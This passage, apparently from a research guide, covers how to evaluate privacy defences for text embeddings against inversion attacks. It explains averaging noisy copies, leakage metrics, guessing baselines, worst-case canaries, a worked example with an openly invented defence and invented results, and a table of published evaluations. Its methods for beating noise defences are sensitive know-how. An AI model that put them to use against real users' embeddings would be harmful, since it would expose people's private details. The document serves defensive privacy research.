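Averaging n independently noised copies of an embedding reduces the noise scale from σ to σ/√n, so an attacker needs (σ/σ′)² copies to reach a lower noise scale σ′.

Averaging 25 copies of an embedding, each with independent noise, reduces σ from 0.05 to 0.01, for example. In Chen and colleagues' tests on GTR, their decoder scored a ROUGE-L of 22.3 at σ = 0.05 and 34.4 at σ = 0.01. Averaging could therefore make a fairly effective defence weak.

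The attacker must work out which vectors belong to the same text, but this is easy when the noise is small. For unit-length embeddings with 768 dimensions and noise of σ = 0.01, the squared distance between two noisy copies of one text is about 0.154, with a standard deviation of 0.008. If two different texts have a cosine similarity of 0.95 before noise is added, the squared distance between their noisy embeddings is about 0.254, so grouping by distance would rarely confuse the two texts.

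Reusing the same noisy vector whenever a text repeats does not fully prevent an attacker from averaging out the noise. If the user adds "please" to a question, the device draws new noise for almost the same embedding, and the attacker can average the two vectors. The evaluator should therefore test averages of 1, 4, 16 and 64 noisy copies, using slightly reworded texts if the defence reuses its noise, and should train the decoders for the lower noise of the averaged vectors.

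### Score the meaning as well as the words

Word overlap can rank a harmless reconstruction above a harmful one. Jin and colleagues give two examples that show this:

| Original | Reconstruction | Token F1 | BiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| what can you eat when you have an attack of diarrhea | what can diarrhea meal be | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| i thought you said you would take up gaming […] i am a gamer | i thought you said you play guitar. i am into baking | 0.54 | 0 |

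The F1 scores are calculated from the full texts, ignoring punctuation. The second reconstruction shares more words with its original than the first does, but it gets the person's hobby wrong, while the first reveals the illness.

BiNLI, Jin and colleagues' score for shared meaning, checks for implication in both directions. Let e(a, b) be 1 if a separate language model judges that a implies b, and 0 otherwise. For N originals xᵢ and reconstructions x̂ᵢ,

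BiNLI = (1/2N) Σ [e(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ) + e(x̂ᵢ, xᵢ)].

A pair scores 1 if each text implies the other and 0.5 if the implication holds in only one direction. This score is a useful addition to word overlap, but it does not measure harm. If the original is "Anna has diabetes and takes insulin", it implies both of the reconstructions "Anna has diabetes" and "Someone takes medicine", but neither implies the original. Both would score 0.5, though only the first reveals who is ill.

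Zhang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original, using emails from the energy company Enron and no added noise. GPT-4 found leaks in 92% of the emails for one encoder, even though F1 was only 21.6 out of 100, and in 86% for another, where F1 was 63.9. One garbled reconstruction still contained "St Lucie", the county the email was about.

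A judge that counts "any information" may accept a reconstruction that would fit almost any office email. The evaluator can make the question stricter by listing the facts in the original, such as a name, a diagnosis or a sum of money, and asking the judge which of them the reconstruction reveals. Running the same judge on reconstructions paired with the wrong originals gives its false-alarm rate.

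Sensitive items need their own recovery score, because common words are easy to recover and dominate any average. Noorbakhsh and colleagues treated the 118 most frequent words and punctuation marks as common and all other tokens as sensitive. At their strictest settings, attackers recovered 88–99% of the common tokens and 54–58% of the sensitive ones. But this division is too crude. In one airline review, attackers recovered "Good" as "nice", and the researchers counted "Good" as a protected sensitive token. A better test scores names, places, dates, diagnoses and amounts separately, and counts a synonym as a leak.

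Finally, the evaluator should examine the decoder's token probabilities, because they can reveal a leak that its output text doesn't show. Suppose a language model without the embedding gives the user's surname a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the decoder gives it 1 in 10. The embedding has provided log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information about the name, even if the decoder writes a different one. An attacker with a short list of suspects could use those probabilities to pick the right person.

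Any automatic judge can make errors that favour one defence. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* addresses this problem for images by also scoring the reconstructions with a second evaluator model. A text study can add a second entailment model or a second judge, and check a sample by hand.

### Measure guessing and look for the worst cases

Every score needs a baseline that shows what an attacker could guess without the embedding. One way to get it is to train the same decoder on shuffled pairs, so that each text has another text's embedding. The decoder then learns the usual wording and topics but nothing about the particular text. If it scores 20 and the real attack scores 24, the embedding has added little. The comparison matters most for short, repetitive texts such as search queries.

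An average can also hide the fact that a defence doesn't protect some people at all. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a "defence" that reveals whether one particular record was in the training data but hides this for all the others. The defence's average looks better as the data set grows, even though the person in that one record has no privacy.

A milder version of the problem appeared in ordinary image data. When the attack was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members as training images, it correctly identified 4% of the training images on average, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time.

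Finding that image took 20,000 trained models, but 64 were enough for a close estimate using canaries, which are records designed to be as vulnerable as the worst real ones. The canaries here were 500 deliberately mislabelled images. The choice mattered, since even the 500 most vulnerable real images averaged only 63%.

For text embeddings, an evaluator could place randomly chosen names in realistic sentences. With 500 equally likely names, a random guess has a 0.2% chance of being right. The sentences should vary in length and subject, because nobody knows in advance which texts a new defence protects worst. The evaluator should run each sentence through the defence many times and attack each noisy copy separately, to see whether the defence always hides the name or does so only for some draws of the noise.

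*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends taking the best attack's result on each item, then averaging. Suppose a search recovers the name in 40% of texts and a decoder recovers it in a different 40%. At least one attack then recovers it in 80% of texts. The 80% figure assumes that the attacker can tell which output is right, and comparing each output's embedding with the target may help.

The report should also state how uncertain the results are. If an attack recovers none of 200 names, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, the upper end of a 95% interval. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* points out that Morris and colleagues did not say how many texts they used in the original noise experiment.

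Training adds more uncertainty, so the evaluator should train each attack several times. Jin and colleagues repeated their test with five random seeds and report a standard deviation of 2.56 × 10⁻⁸ for BiNLI. But with N test texts, BiNLI changes in steps of 1/(2N), so a standard deviation that small would require millions of texts. The figure is probably the variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.00016. Even this small value does not measure how much the score would vary if the attacker were retrained.

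### A worked example

DecoyMix is an invented defence, and the test results below are invented too. It protects questions that staff send to a customer-support search engine. Before sending a question, the device writes a decoy with a different customer's name and embeds both versions. If z is the embedding of the real question and u that of the decoy, the device sends

y = 0.4z + 0.6u + ε, with σ = 0.005.

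The search engine still finds the right help page because both questions are about the same problem. Suppose z and u have length 1 and a cosine of 0.93. Ignoring the noise, y is 0.22 away from the real question and 0.15 away from the decoy, so an attacker who looks for the closest match will find the wrong name.

Before the test, the evaluator sets two requirements. DecoyMix must keep at least 97% of search quality, and for every attack, the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of names recovered must not exceed 5%. The attacker has the encoder, the DecoyMix software and public questions, but receives only one copy of each hidden question. The test uses 1,000 questions, each with a name drawn at random from a list of 500.

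DecoyMix keeps 98% of the original search quality (NDCG@10 falls from 0.412 to 0.404), so it passes the utility test. The next table gives the results of the first three attacks. The retrained decoder's clean score comes from a version trained on clean embeddings.

| Attack | Names recovered, clean | Names recovered, protected | 95% interval | Token F1, protected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
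| Guessing without the embedding | 0.2% | 0.2% | exact | 18 | baseline |
| Embedding-guided search | 58% | 0.9% | 0.5–1.7% | 62 | passes |
| Vec2Text, static | 83% | 1.4% | 0.8–2.3% | 66 | passes |
| One-pass decoder, retrained | 64% | 52% | 49–55% | 64 | fails |

The retrained decoder has learned that y contains traces of two names and that the weaker trace comes from the real one. The noise did not remove this information, since replacing the real name with another would move y by about 0.15, which is 30 times the noise scale. The search and Vec2Text failed because they treated y as the embedding of a single text.

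Token F1 would not have exposed the problem, because it is almost the same for all three attacks. They all recover the rest of the question, and their outputs differ only in the name.

The evaluator can reject DecoyMix at this point without running the other attackers, because someone with the software and public questions can recover about half of the customers' names from single embeddings. The results do not show that DecoyMix "stops optimisation attacks", because the search did not use the decoy rule. A search that mixed each guess with possible decoys before comparing it with y might well succeed.

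If DecoyMix had passed all seven attacks, the evaluator could conclude only that none of them recovered more than 5% of the names from this encoder at the tested budgets. The evaluator would still need to test repeated releases. If the device chose a new decoy each time, averaging ten copies would leave the real question with a weight of 0.4 and each decoy with 0.06. The real name would then have more weight than any decoy name, and even an ordinary search might find it.

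### What the published evaluations tested

No published evaluation has run all seven attackers on the same embeddings. The table shows what the main ones did.

| Evaluation | Attacks on protected embeddings | Retrained attacker scored last? | Search quality measured? | Main leakage measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Vec2Text | No | Yes | BLEU |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Vec2Text | Yes | Yes | BLEU, token F1, exact match |
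| Liu and colleagues | One-pass decoder, network that reverses the defence | Yes, for one task | Yes, for questions | Token F1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ZSinvert | Not needed for the search | No, cited from earlier work | Token F1, cosine |
| Chen and colleagues | One-pass decoder (ALGEN) | Partly, by refitting the map | No, classification only | ROUGE-L |
| Tang and colleagues | Vec2Text | No | No, classification only | BLEU |
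| Jin and colleagues | Vec2Text, one-pass decoders | No, the defender updated last | Yes | BLEU-2, exact match, BiNLI, token ranks |
| Tsai and colleagues | Vec2Text, one-pass decoder, word classifier | Yes | Yes | Sensitive words recovered |
| Wang and colleagues | ZSinvert, Vec2Text, denoising decoder | Yes | No | BLEU, token F1, ROUGE-L, cosine |

In the table, only Wang and colleagues tested both a pure search and learned decoders on the same noisy embeddings. But they gave ZSinvert only noisy outputs from the encoder.

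Tsai and colleagues retrained all their attackers, measured search quality and counted sensitive words, so their results are the most useful for judging how much a defence harms search quality and what it protects. They did not test a search-based attack or a denoising decoder.

None of the nine evaluations tested an attack that averages several noisy embeddings of the same hidden text. Wang and colleagues considered repeated queries only as a way for the attacker to measure σ. Chen and colleagues ran their decoder on random vectors as a guessing baseline, but neither Jin and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a guessing baseline for their noise tests.

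The most informative next experiment would add DAEI and ZSinvert with a clean encoder to the attacks that Tsai and colleagues ran, on the same GTR embeddings and at closely spaced noise levels. The code for DAEI and ZSinvert is public, so most of the work would be retraining the decoders at each noise level.
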